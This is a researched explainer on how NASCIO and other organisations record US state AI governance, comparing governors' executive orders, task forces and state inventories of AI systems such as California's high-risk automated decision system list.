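# How NASCIO tracks state AI executive orders, task forces and inventories

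## What does NASCIO record about state AI governance, and how complete are its lists?

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) represents the officials who run information technology for US state governments. According to the profile at the end of its *Your AI Blueprint* (2023), NASCIO was founded in 1969, and its members are chief information officers and other technology executives and managers from the states, the territories and the District of Columbia. A state chief information officer (CIO) heads the state's central technology office. NASCIO holds conferences for these officials, publishes research for them and represents their interests to the federal government.

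States began writing rules for their own use of AI in earnest in 2023, after generative AI (GenAI) tools, which produce text, images and code on request, came into general use. AI first appeared in NASCIO's annual list of CIOs' top ten priorities in the 2024 edition. Since then, the association has gathered information on state AI governance in five places: a list of links in the Blueprint, a web page on state policies, a map of task forces and two surveys. Each serves a different purpose, and readers who want to know which states have rules in force also need other lists.

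NASCIO has a reason to show a lot of state AI activity, though that does not make its counts wrong. Congress has considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and in late 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the federal government to sue states that regulate AI and to cut their funding (MultiState, 2025). Both moves are part of a federal push for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. NASCIO's *2026 Federal Advocacy Priorities* (2026) opposes blanket moratoriums and, under the heading "States Leading the Way", cites the policies that states have already adopted.

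### Orders, statutes and policies

Much of the disagreement between lists comes from the legal form of the documents. An executive order is a governor's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds state agencies but generally not private companies, and a later governor can withdraw it. Virginia's 2023 document is an executive directive, a similar instrument that most lists treat as an order. A statute passes through the legislature and stays in force until the legislature changes it. An agency policy usually comes from the CIO's office and may be a binding standard or only advice. *How U.S. States Regulate Government Use of AI*, a review by Smarsh, a company that sells record-keeping software, notes that states often combine these forms.

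Some states create AI task forces by executive order and others by statute. An AI task force here means any group of officials, with or without outside members, that a state sets up to study AI or advise on it, including those called councils, committees or boards. Oklahoma's governor created one by order in September 2023, while a statute signed in June 2023 created Texas's AI Advisory Council. The National Governors Association's *State Resource List* (2024) includes both. In Kansas, the state's technology office wrote a generative AI policy, and the governor directed that it apply to the executive branch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes that memo alongside executive orders, while NASCIO files it under policies.

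Governors can withdraw executive orders, so a list of these orders needs deletions as well as additions. In *State of the States 2026*, NASCIO's executive director, Doug Robinson (2026), counted 39 elections for governor in 2026, including 21 in which the incumbent was term-limited or retiring.

### What NASCIO publishes

The Blueprint is a three-page guide for states writing AI plans, with twelve pieces of advice and a page of links. Two of the twelve are to create an advisory board or task force and to inventory the AI tools that agencies already have. NASCIO's staff chose the links as reading for CIOs who are writing a plan, and Government Technology's *NASCIO Resource Offers States 12 Key Considerations for AI* called them a "collection" of orders and policies. NASCIO gave no total and did not promise to keep the links current.

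NASCIO's web listing on artificial intelligence also has an entry titled "State AI Use Policies". The title suggests that it collects policies governing employees' use of AI. The entry doesn't give a date, the number of states or a note on revisions, so it can't support a count, and it is unclear how NASCIO maintains the page.

The map of task forces appears in *Generative AI in the States*, slides that Robinson (2025) showed to a task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures on 8 February 2025. The map, titled "State AI Committees and Task Forces", shows NASCIO's own tally as of January 2025. Its key has a single entry, "Committee/Task Force", so a reader cannot tell whether a governor, a legislature or a CIO created a body, or whether it still meets. The total can also vary widely depending on which bodies the label covers. In mid-2025 Brookings' *How different states are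 approaching AI* found that 24 states had created a group to study AI and another 10 had given the job to a standing committee, so a map of "committees and task forces" could reasonably shade 24 states or 34.

The State CIO Survey, which NASCIO runs every year, is the oldest of the five and the only one on a fixed schedule. For NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), the sixteenth, 51 state and territory CIOs answered questions on eight topics in the summer, and the association released the results on 13 October, according to NASCIO's *State CIOs Navigate Through Uncertainty* (2025). On GenAI, the CIOs selected all the measures their state had in place from a list that included a governance framework, an advisory committee and an inventory of uses. The answers are self-reported, and NASCIO publishes the percentages and the names of the participating states but not each state's answers.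 Most states say they have an inventory, but the published results do not show which ones.

On 17 November 2026 NASCIO added its first State AI Officer Survey, addressed to the people whom states have put in charge of their AI work, whatever their job title. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported that 33 states and territories took part. The same publication also gives NASCIO's own count, which found at least 46 states with someone in charge of AI and 25 with someone who has "AI" in their title. At least 13 of those 46 states are therefore missing from the survey answers.

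NASCIO says it has tracked these posts since 2023, when fewer than 20 percent of states had a chief AI officer "or a similar title". That figure is fairly compared with the 25 states that now have AI in a title. The count of 46 also includes people who direct AI under other titles, so comparing it with the 2023 figure would exaggerate the growth.

That head count is the nearest thing NASCIO has to a running tally, though it counts people rather than rules. The Blueprint's links and the map each date from a single month, and the surveys are periodic. Only the policies page has a format suited to continuous updating, and its listing shows no update schedule. On this evidence, NASCIO does not run a continuously updated tracker of state AI governance.

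### The Blueprint's list, tested against others of its time

The Blueprint, published on 12 December 2023, has five links under "State Executive Orders on AI", to documents from Virginia, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Oklahoma. It has five more under "State Generative AI Policies", for Kansas, New Jersey, South Dakota, Utah and Washington. New Jersey is in both groups, so the ten links cover nine states. A third group, "Other Government Resources", includes federal documents, local ones from Boston, New York City and Santa Cruz County, and a California report on the benefits and risks of GenAI.

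California's report was the first product of an executive order Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 6 September 2023. NASCIO's list does not include the order itself.

Two other organisations were compiling lists that winter. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, last updated its comparison on 6 December 2023, six days before the Blueprint appeared. The National Governors Association issued version 6.0 of its resource list on 11 January 2024. The table shows how these lists, and a later count by the governors' association, cover the eight states in the Forum's comparison. The table's dates come from the January 2024 list.

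| State and document | NASCIO, December 2023 | Future of Privacy Forum, December 2023 | National Governors Association, January 2024 | National Governors Association, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, policy memo, 31 July 2023 | As a policy | Yes | As a policy | No |
| Wisconsin, order, 23 August 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, order, 6 September 2023 | Only a report written under it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
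| Pennsylvania, order, 20 September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia, directive, 20 September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oklahoma, order, 25 September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey, order, 10 October 2023 | Yes, and a separate policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oregon, order, 28 November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By these lists, NASCIO linked to five of the seven governors' orders and directives then in existence, omitting Oregon's and California's. Oregon's absence might be a matter of timing, since its governor signed only two weeks before the Blueprint came out, although the Future of Privacy Forum had already listed it. California's order was three months old, so timing doesn't explain its absence. It also fits the category, because it directs state agencies on their use of GenAI, and the Future of Privacy Forum judged it the most prescriptive of all the state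 orders. The most likely explanation is that NASCIO was choosing useful examples rather than compiling a complete list, and thought the report more useful than the order behind it.

The policy half of NASCIO's list also has gaps. By September 2023, New Hampshire and Vermont had codes of ethics for AI, and Maine's technology office had issued a cybersecurity directive on AI. NASCIO's list omits all three, though the National Governors Association included them. The governors' list, in turn, omits South Dakota and Utah, which NASCIO includes. The governors' association described its list as not "complete or comprehensive" and invited readers to send in missing links.

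The total across these lists for the end of 2023 depends on what is counted. NASCIO lists five states under its heading for executive orders. Adding California and Oregon makes seven. The Future of Privacy Forum reached eight because it counted "executive orders (EO) or policy memos" and therefore included Kansas. Counting policies from technology offices, whether or not a governor backed them, adds South Dakota, Utah, Washington, Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, for a total of at least fourteen. Including statutes adds Connecticut, which required an inventory of AI uses, and Texas, which created its council. That brings the total to at least sixteen, more than three times the number under NASCIO's heading.

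### Later totals

By spring 2025 the number of orders had doubled. The National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*, from a briefing for governors' lawyers on 29 April, named "at least fourteen" states whose governors had issued them. These are the seven states with orders or directives from 2023, plus Alabama, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Rhode Island and Washington. Kansas dropped off the list because its memo is not an order. For Maine and Washington, the 2023 lists had included only documents from their technology offices.

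The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, also counted fourteen in early 2025, but its analyst Madeliene Dwyer reviewed orders from 13 states and Washington, D.C., which is not on the governors' list. StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency* reported her finding that states generally each define AI in their own way. This also makes the orders harder to count, because an order on "automated systems" or "generative AI" may or may not qualify as an AI order, depending on who compiles the list.

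Government Technology's *Is Your Government AI-Ready?* is closer to a tracker in design. The trade magazine built interactive maps from a legislation database, its own story archive and agency websites, and promised regular updates. The maps include cities and counties as well as states, and sort entries by function: task forces, governance rules and inventories, projects mandated by legislatures, and AI officials or offices. They cover much more than the Blueprint's links, especially legislation and local government, but they are a poor check on its list of orders because they put task forces ordered by governors in the same category as those created by legislatures.

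Two states that were not among the fourteen have since issued executive orders on AI, so at least sixteen states have now had such an order at some point. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) lists one from North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein. Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe's *Executive Order 26-02* called for a strategic framework for AI in state government.

Other new orders don't change the number of states counted. In 2026 Newsom signed one to speed up independent oversight of AI, StateScoop reported, but every count of states with orders except NASCIO's already included California. That October, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, issued a directive that is hard to classify. It concerns attacks that use AI, according to StateScoop's *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks* (2026), so a list of governors' actions on AI should include it, but a list of rules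 for agencies' own use of AI could reasonably leave it out.

The latest overall count comes from an undated review by Smarsh, which had appeared by September 2026. It found that 49 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) had issued some form of AI guidance to their agencies, with Florida and Wyoming the exceptions. Twelve based their rules on a statute and 17 on a governor's executive order. Smarsh sells products for complying with such rules and does not name the 17, so its count of 17 deserves some caution. The sixteen states above and the District of Columbia also total 17, but the match may be a coincidence, because Wisconsin's order is mainly about the state's workforce and might not count as guidance to agencies.

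## What do the governors' orders require, and what have the task forces done?

Nearly every governor's order on AI creates a group to study the subject, according to the National Governors Association's February 2024 briefing for governors' lawyers, *Briefing on Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*. These groups usually include the state's chief technology, data and privacy officers, and most must send the governor a report or an action plan. The orders differ more in what they require of everyone else. Some give agencies tasks with deadlines and name the officials who must approve new uses of AI, while others require nothing of agencies until the group reports.

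### California, Pennsylvania and Virginia

California's first order, Executive Order N-12-23, gave existing agencies a schedule of work running to January 2025 and did not create a task force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 6 September 2023. Four agencies had 60 days to report on the most useful applications of GenAI in state government and on the risks, especially in "high-risk" cases where a tool makes decisions about people's access to essential goods and services. Within those 60 days, every department also had to appoint a senior manager to list its high-risk GenAI uses and send the list to the Department of Technology.

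The later tasks build on that early work. By January 2024 the agencies had to issue guidelines for buying and using GenAI, and by March they had to set up "sandboxes", closed environments where departments could test tools. An analysis of how GenAI could threaten the state's energy infrastructure was also due by March, with a classified briefing for the governor. Training for state workers was due by July 2024, along with guidelines for judging how a tool might affect vulnerable communities. By January 2025 the state had to apply what it had learned to its project approvals and contract terms.

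Some of these duties are weak. Departments had to "consider" pilot projects by July 2024, so a department could comply without running one. The order provides no money and no outside reviewer, and the agencies that wrote the guidelines decide how often to revisit them.

Pennsylvania's order relies on principles and a board. Governor Josh Shapiro signed *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023) on 20 September 2023. It lists ten core values, such as accuracy, privacy and fairness, that agencies must weigh when they design, buy or use GenAI. Most are general, but the one on transparency requires agencies that use GenAI to create content for public-facing services to disclose that use and any testing for bias.

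The order also created a Generative AI Governing Board of twelve officials, which meets monthly under the secretary of administration. The board reviews agencies' requests to use GenAI for bias, security and fit with the core values, and sends its recommendations to the Office of Administration. That office writes the policies and trains the employees who use the tools. The order sets no deadlines for this work and provides no money. Like California's, it creates no rights that a resident could enforce in court.

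Virginia acted in two steps, the first on the day Shapiro signed his order. Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Directive 5, the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required the Office of Regulatory Management, working with the state CIO and cabinet secretaries, to review existing law and recommend uniform standards for agencies' use of AI. The office also had to plan for AI's effects on schools, jobs and electricity demand. All of this work was due by 15 December 2023, less than three months later.

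Executive Order 30 followed on 18 January 2024 and made standards of this kind binding on agencies. According to the law firm Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia’s AI Executive Order*, the order put into effect a policy standard, a technical standard and guidelines for schools and colleges. It also called for a task force and set an October 2024 deadline for law enforcement standards. Under the policy standard, an agency may use AI only where it is the best way to get a good result for citizens. The agency must describe the model, its inputs and its data before deployment, and attach a disclaimer when AI helps produce a decision about a person or business.

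Virginia's approval process is the most demanding of the three. Slides from the Virginia IT Agency's *EO 30 agency information session* describe the steps for institutions that don't use the state's technology portfolio system. The institution enters the AI system in a registry and submits a request, which goes through a governance review. The state CIO then makes a recommendation, and the cabinet secretary responsible for the institution gives final approval. Neither California's order nor Pennsylvania's names an official who must approve each use.

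Virginia was also the only one of the three to attach money to its order. The governor's release, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), announced $600,000 for pilots in state agencies. It calls the funds "proposed", so they still depended on the legislature passing his budget, although a summary of the order by the Virginia Community College System describes them as an allocation.

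| | California, N-12-23 | Pennsylvania, 2023-19 | Virginia, Directive 5 | Virginia, Order 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body created | None | Governing board of twelve officials | None | Task force of outside experts |
| Risk assessment | Report on risks within 60 days; energy infrastructure analysis by March 2024 | Board reviews agencies' requests for bias and security | Review of existing law and of effects on the state workforce | Review of each system before approval |
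| Procurement rules | Guidelines by January 2024; new contract terms by January 2025 | Board recommends procedures | None | Technical standard covers purchases |
| Training | For state workers, by July 2024 | For employees who use GenAI | Plans for schools and the workforce | Guidelines for schools and colleges |
| Pilots | Sandboxes by March 2024; departments consider pilots by July 2024 | Board identifies promising uses | Office identifies areas for pilots | $600,000 in proposed funds |
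| Inventory duty | High-risk GenAI uses, within 60 days and then kept up to date | None | None | Registry run by the state's IT agency |

### Orders that lean on a task force

The 2023 orders in New Jersey, Oklahoma and Wisconsin centred on task forces. New Jersey's task force was purely advisory, studying AI and recommending what the government should do, but the order also required agencies to write an AI policy and develop training for executive branch staff. Oklahoma's had to produce principles and a governance framework, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the framework had to emphasise data management, monitoring of models and human oversight. Oklahoma was also the only state in the Forum's comparison to make every agency head assign one person to become an expert on AI.

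Wisconsin's order required its task force to write an action plan covering GenAI's likely effects on jobs and major industries, with proposals for education and workforce programmes. The order set no deadline and included no rules for state employees who use GenAI tools. Kansas's policy memo from the same summer bars employees from entering confidential state data into these tools and requires a person to review the responses.

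### How task forces differ

The legal basis of a task force determines who can end it. The governor can end one created by executive order, the legislature can end one created by statute, and the head of an agency can end one that the agency set up by its own decision. Some arrangements are looser. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to consult "national experts" on AI safety, without specifying how many, who they should be or how often they should meet.

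A body's title doesn't reliably show how much power it has. Pennsylvania's "governing" board can only make recommendations, even when an agency asks to use a particular tool. Virginia's task force could advise on whether agencies' uses of AI complied with Executive Order 30, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force*, but the cabinet secretaries made the decision.

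Who sits on a task force probably matters more than its formal remit. Officials or their designees hold all twelve seats on Pennsylvania's board, and its chair, the secretary of administration, runs the office that receives its recommendations, so the board's advice reaches people who can act on it immediately. Virginia's members came from universities, think tanks, non-profits and companies. They brought knowledge that officials might lack, but they ran no agencies and depended on the governor's staff to take up their ideas.

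Some bodies are temporary and others are permanent, though the plans don't always show which. Pennsylvania's board has no end date. Virginia's task force ended with Youngkin's term, though it also looked permanent at the start because it was to hold public meetings and make recommendations twice a year, and replace members who left.

### Two bodies and an expert group, from creation to result

Pennsylvania moved quickly. When Governor Shapiro signed the order, he announced that the board would meet the following week to help decide what guidance employees needed. A month later, *Building on Governor Shapiro's Executive Order* (Governor of Pennsylvania, 2023) reported that the Office of Administration had issued a first policy on GenAI and opened a website for employees' comments. The release also announced that an AI centre at Pennsylvania State University would advise the board.

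The order doesn't require a final report from the board, so outsiders have to trace its influence through the Office of Administration's policies. That is hard because the releases come from the governor's staff and don't show which parts of the first policy the board proposed. The board meets monthly and could have met only once or twice before the policy came out, so the office's staff probably drafted most of it.

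Virginia's task force took much longer to start. Youngkin named its members on 16 October 2024, nine months after he signed the order, in the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM AI Task Force Agenda* (2024) lists member introductions that December, followed by discussions of how Virginia could "win in the AI space" and then of guardrails.

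The Virginia AI Task Force finished with the *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy*, dated 14 January 2026, which covers education, the workforce, energy, the law and state government. Its main proposal for state agencies was to update the approval process so that they could make better use of AI. The task force expected that agencies could then reuse tools the state had already approved. It wanted legislators to regulate private companies only where existing law left a gap and other methods had clearly failed.

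Much of the strategy describes programmes that were already running, such as a website offering Virginians free AI courses from Google. The task force also urged agencies to keep using AI to find regulations they could cut. Youngkin had already ordered an AI-driven review of the state's regulations in July 2025, as WSLS's *Governor Youngkin issues executive order* (2025) reported. Crediting the task force with these policies would overstate its role, since the state had adopted them before the strategy came out.

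The newer proposals had little chance because Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger was signing her own orders three days after the strategy's date, and by September she had set out a different approach. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* blames AI companies for putting Virginians at risk and calls on states to act because the federal government has not. It creates a "rapid-response" task force, supported by an AI Policy Planning Unit.

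The order also sets out what data centre operators must do for local communities, the environment and the power grid. The earlier task force had concentrated on preparing sites and speeding up approvals for new power. Under both the order and the task force's advice, households shouldn't pay higher electricity bills because of data centres. Beyer (2026), in *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*, noted that the order did not impose a moratorium on development. Within eight months, however, Virginia's policy on regulation had moved away from the task force's advice, and none of the task force's recommendations has clearly become law.

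California is the clearest example of advice leading to legislation, although the law governs companies rather than state agencies. In 2024, Newsom convened a group of AI researchers, who published a report in June 2025 on safeguards for the most advanced AI models. Later that year he signed Senate Bill 53, which sets baseline safety requirements for those models and which he said built on the group's recommendations. The law took effect in 2026.

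### Do task forces put off decisions?

Agencies in Virginia and Pennsylvania didn't have to wait for the task forces to finish before getting AI rules, because a permanent office in each state had the job of writing them. Virginia's standards took effect nine months before its task force had any members, and Pennsylvania had a policy within a month.

The objection is stronger when the order assigns that job to no one else. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the orders in Wisconsin and Oregon only created a task force to study AI and recommend solutions. Under such an order, agencies get no new rules until the task force reports and someone with authority acts on the report.

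Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the California governor's September 2026 order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for AI models. The state had passed Senate Bill 53 in the meantime, but it returned to the question of shutting down dangerous models only after a run of alarming incidents. The order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to make recommendations. These recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

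These are only a few cases, and governors' offices supplied much of the evidence. The cases suggest that delay depends less on whether a state has a task force than on whether it also sets a near deadline and assigns an agency to act.

### Where the orders stand in late 2026

California has added to its 2023 order, N-12-23, without replacing it. Newsom's two 2026 orders both cite it and list what agencies produced under it, including procurement guidelines and pilots for traffic congestion, road safety, rebuilding permits and firefighting. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page also lists a July 2024 workforce report and a February 2025 guide for state bodies. There is no sign that Pennsylvania's order has changed.

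The position in Virginia is less certain. Executive Directive 5 was largely complete once the Office of Regulatory Management delivered its recommendations. Executive Order 30's standards for agencies are probably still in force, although its task force no longer exists and the governor who signed it has left office. On 17 January the Governor of Virginia (2026) rescinded by name a 2025 Youngkin order on immigration enforcement, but no similar withdrawal of Executive Order 30 has been found.

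California's order on AI vendors is the most important addition to the rules for government's own use of AI. The earlier order dealt mostly with how agencies choose and use GenAI. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, covers the companies that sell it, on the reasoning that public purchasing is "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" to influence a market. It gave two departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would have to explain its safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and civil rights violations (including unlawful surveillance).

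By the same deadline, the Government Operations Agency had to make separate recommendations for changing the rules on suspending contractors or making them ineligible. The changes would keep state bodies from doing business with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. StateScoop described California in November 2026 as having expanded its oversight of AI vendors. The order begins that expansion, but it asks for recommendations, and vendors face new obligations only when the state writes the certifications into its contracts.

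The order requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. This protects California's freedom to choose its suppliers while it is in a dispute with the federal government over who may regulate AI.

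The order also required agencies, within the same 120 days, to give employees access to vetted GenAI tools, expand training and develop a pilot website or app that groups public services by life event, such as starting a business or recovering from a disaster. The Department of Technology had to issue guidance on watermarking images and video that agencies make or substantially alter with AI.

The other new orders are mostly about dangers from AI outside government, though Spanberger's October directive on AI-related cyberattacks also orders an independent review of weaknesses in the state's own systems, as Potomac Local News' *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026) reported. Newsom's September order speeds up two new California laws on independent checks of AI systems. By 1 May 2027, the Government Operations Agency must publish application rules for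 the organisations that will assess AI models, and by 1 December 2027 it must complete the groundwork for a register of AI auditors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either date, but the duties would remain even if his successor withdrew the order, because they come from statute.

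## What is in the state inventories of AI uses, and who can see them?

An AI use-case inventory lists the AI systems that state agencies use or plan to use. A state can apply its AI rules only to systems that somebody has identified. Some governors' orders call for an inventory, and several states require one by statute. NASCIO recommended an inventory in its Blueprint partly because agencies can use AI without knowing it, when an update adds AI features to a product they have had for years. A review that starts with a new purchase would miss those features.

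The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services publishes a list of 28 systems that suggests how common this is. It includes Microsoft Office, Teams and Adobe Acrobat, none of which began as an AI product. Mentimeter, which staff use for polls at meetings, is listed because it has an optional AI feature for writing the polls.

### How a state makes an inventory

A state must first decide which systems count as AI. Vermont's law, the General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*, covers any algorithm that uses "data-based analytics" to make or support a government decision. Read literally, that includes some spreadsheets. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services raised this problem in its *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022) and asked legislators to narrow the scope. They haven't, but the agency left spell checkers, spam filters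 and phone assistants out of its first inventory. Connecticut's definition of AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and its inventory includes Grammarly.

Other states' inventories are narrower. New York's law, set out in the State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*, covers only systems that may "directly impact the public", and California's law covers only high-risk ones. A short list may therefore reflect a narrow definition rather than little use of AI.

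The technology office then asks agencies what AI they have. Mississippi's office sent every state agency a request on 15 April 2025, with answers due by 1 June. According to Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 AI Inventory Report* (2025), agencies could fill in a standard spreadsheet or, if they weren't using or considering AI, send a letter from the agency head saying so. The office then listed the agencies that hadn't replied. The letter makes a named official answerable for a "no", though an official who doesn't know that an update added AI to a product could sign it in good faith.

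The inventory form limits what readers can learn. The Connecticut General Assembly (2023) required at least four items for each system: its name and vendor, its capabilities and uses, its role in any decision, and whether it had an impact assessment before deployment. Vermont also asks what data go in and come out, whether an independent party has tested the system for bias, who else gets the data, and what the system costs. Neither list has a column for risk level, although Vermont describes each system's effect on residents, usually as direct or indirect.

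Connecticut's technology bureau has committed to adding systems to the state's inventory as agencies adopt them and to checking the whole list every year. Vermont's agency must include an update in its annual report to the legislature.

### One entry, field by field

California's Employment Development Department uses a system to detect fraud in unemployment insurance claims. The table shows the main fields of the system's entry in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026).

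| Field | What the department reported |
|---|---|
| Name and vendor | Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect |
| Purpose | To check identities and sort claims by fraud risk into high, medium and low |
| People affected | Claimants for unemployment insurance |
| Data | Name, address, phone number or date of birth; criminal record; location of a mobile device |
| Effect on decisions | Supports requests for more information, which help determine eligibility |
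| Risk level | High-risk, because it affects access to unemployment benefits |
| Accuracy and bias | Monitoring with the vendor, using measures such as false positives; internal reviews |
| Ways to contest | Staff review all output; claimants can supply documents and take a refusal to an administrative law judge |

A claimant can learn from the entry that the state may consider a criminal record or a phone's location when it looks for fraud. The entry gives no error rate, number of flagged claims or findings from the bias reviews. Those figures matter because legitimate claims can be flagged. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers California government, reported that the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after using Thomson Reuters tools to score claims. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate.

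Vermont and Connecticut also list fraud tools but classify them differently. Vermont's tax system scores returns for fraud risk and can hold a return for later processing. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the effect on residents as "indirect" and the system's bias status as "not tested". Connecticut lists the Kelmar Fraud Index, which checks claims for fraud, and answers "No" under decision-making.

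That "No" is hard to defend, because the statute's question covers systems that inform or materially support a decision as well as those that make one. Connecticut gives the same answer for 27 of its 28 systems, including software that scores students' test responses. The one "Yes" is for CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity product. Whoever filled in the column seems to have thought the question was whether the software acts alone.

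### How California went from none to six

California's agencies declared no high-risk systems, as the press reported in 2025. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records replies from 198 of 204 agencies, none of which reported a high-risk system.

The definition could explain some of these answers. Under Assembly Bill 302, the 2023 law behind the inventory, a system counts as high-risk only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces a person's judgement. The decision must also have a "legal or similarly significant effect", including on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Unemployment benefits aren't on that list, so an official might have thought the law left them out, though the word "including" suggests that the six areas are only examples.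 The law also exempts databases and other compilations of data. The Department of Rehabilitation later relied on that exemption to withdraw a system it had first reported as high-risk.

Self-reporting explains the prisons' answer better than the definition does, since the law names criminal justice. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the corrections department has used COMPAS, which scores prisoners, for at least a decade. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters in 2025 that it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that he knew only what they reported.

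Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson requested the data behind the first report. According to their CalMatters commentary, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency, and no evidence of further inquiry.

The second inventory, released in June 2026, used the same legal definition, but this time the technology department questioned agencies about their answers. The inventory lists six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, including a risk score that can exclude prisoners from community re-entry programmes. California State University reported exam-monitoring software and a detector of AI-written essays, and the sixth is the unemployment fraud system. The inventory also lists a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals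 to children, and an abandoned trial of a chatbot for screening job applicants.

The new checks did more to remove systems from the inventory than to find missing ones. The technology department interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six agencies withdrew seven systems after reconsidering the definition. Agencies that had answered "no" could send a late correction, but the department describes no interviews with them. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems they believe agencies should have reported. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the "risk" of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes.

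CalMatters also noted that Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the university's contract for ChatGPT were missing. These are weaker examples of omissions because the legislature did not ask for a list of all AI, and a tool for drafting documents isn't high-risk under the law unless someone uses it to help make a significant decision about a person.

### Public, complete and current

| State and list | Entries | Latest edition found | Can the public read it? |
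|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, automated decision systems | 26 | 20 January 2026 | Yes, in the technology agency's annual report |
| Connecticut, AI systems | 28 | 8 December 2025 | Yes, on a web page and as open data |
| California, high-risk automated decision systems | 8, of which 6 are in use | June 2026 | Yes, in a report to the legislature |
| California, high-risk GenAI uses | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
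| New York, AI that directly affects the public | 19 | 30 December 2025 | Yes, as open data |

Governor Newsom's 2023 order called for California's GenAI list. When CalMatters asked for a copy, the Department of Technology refused. Its chief information security officer, Vitaliy Panych, called disclosure an unnecessary security risk.

New York's list is public but incomplete. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had entries. The list omits the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used to detect fraud since 2010. It includes the homeland security agency's use of Dataminr, which monitors for threats, but not the State Police's use of it. The technology office attached a warning that it had not independently validated the entries. Its director, Dru Rai, told legislators that agencies might have withheld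 systems for safety or privacy reasons, and guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". The next edition is due on 30 December 2026.

Vermont's inventory has grown from 11 entries in 2022 to 26 in the latest edition, but some of the information looks old. The agency described Brainware, a product for sorting documents, as "not yet in use" in 2022 and again in 2026. In 2022 it also expected to replace another product, CloudHealth, within the year, but the latest edition still lists CloudHealth and not its replacement. The law requires costs for every system. The first edition gave dollar figures for two, and the latest gives none, with a note that the agency is still gathering them.

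The Vermont agency openly lists 15 of the 26 entries as "not tested" for bias and another five as "unknown". Connecticut reports an impact assessment for each of its 28 systems but doesn't publish the results in the inventory, so readers can't tell how thorough the assessments were.

Connecticut's list may also miss the hidden uses that worried NASCIO. The law covers systems "used by any state agency", but State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes the inventory as a list of approved tools. A chatbot that an employee uses without approval would not appear in it. That web page has no date, and the date in the table comes from the matching dataset, State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory*.

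Maryland has a newer public list, which omits some of what agencies must record. The state's law, reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, requires agencies to record whether a system had an impact assessment and to summarise the latest results. The public version, State of Maryland's *Maryland AI Use Cases*, has only three columns: system, title and use case. These can conflict, as in one agency's entry for Zoom's AI assistant, which has the title "Predictive Healthcare Analytics" and a description about transcribing public meetings.

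### The argument over publication

Accountability is the best-supported reason to publish the inventories. Reporters could compare California's empty inventory and New York's short one with systems they already knew about, and the gaps became public. The evidence that this scrutiny improved the lists is weaker. California's technology department says its second list is longer because it questioned agencies more closely, but it doesn't explain in its report why it began doing so.

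Publishing the inventories should also help agencies learn from each other. Connecticut tells any agency considering an AI tool to read the inventory first. The inventory names the agency using each system, unless several agencies use it, so an official could find a colleague with experience of the same product. However, none of the states' documents gives an example of this, and one-line descriptions don't show whether a tool worked well.

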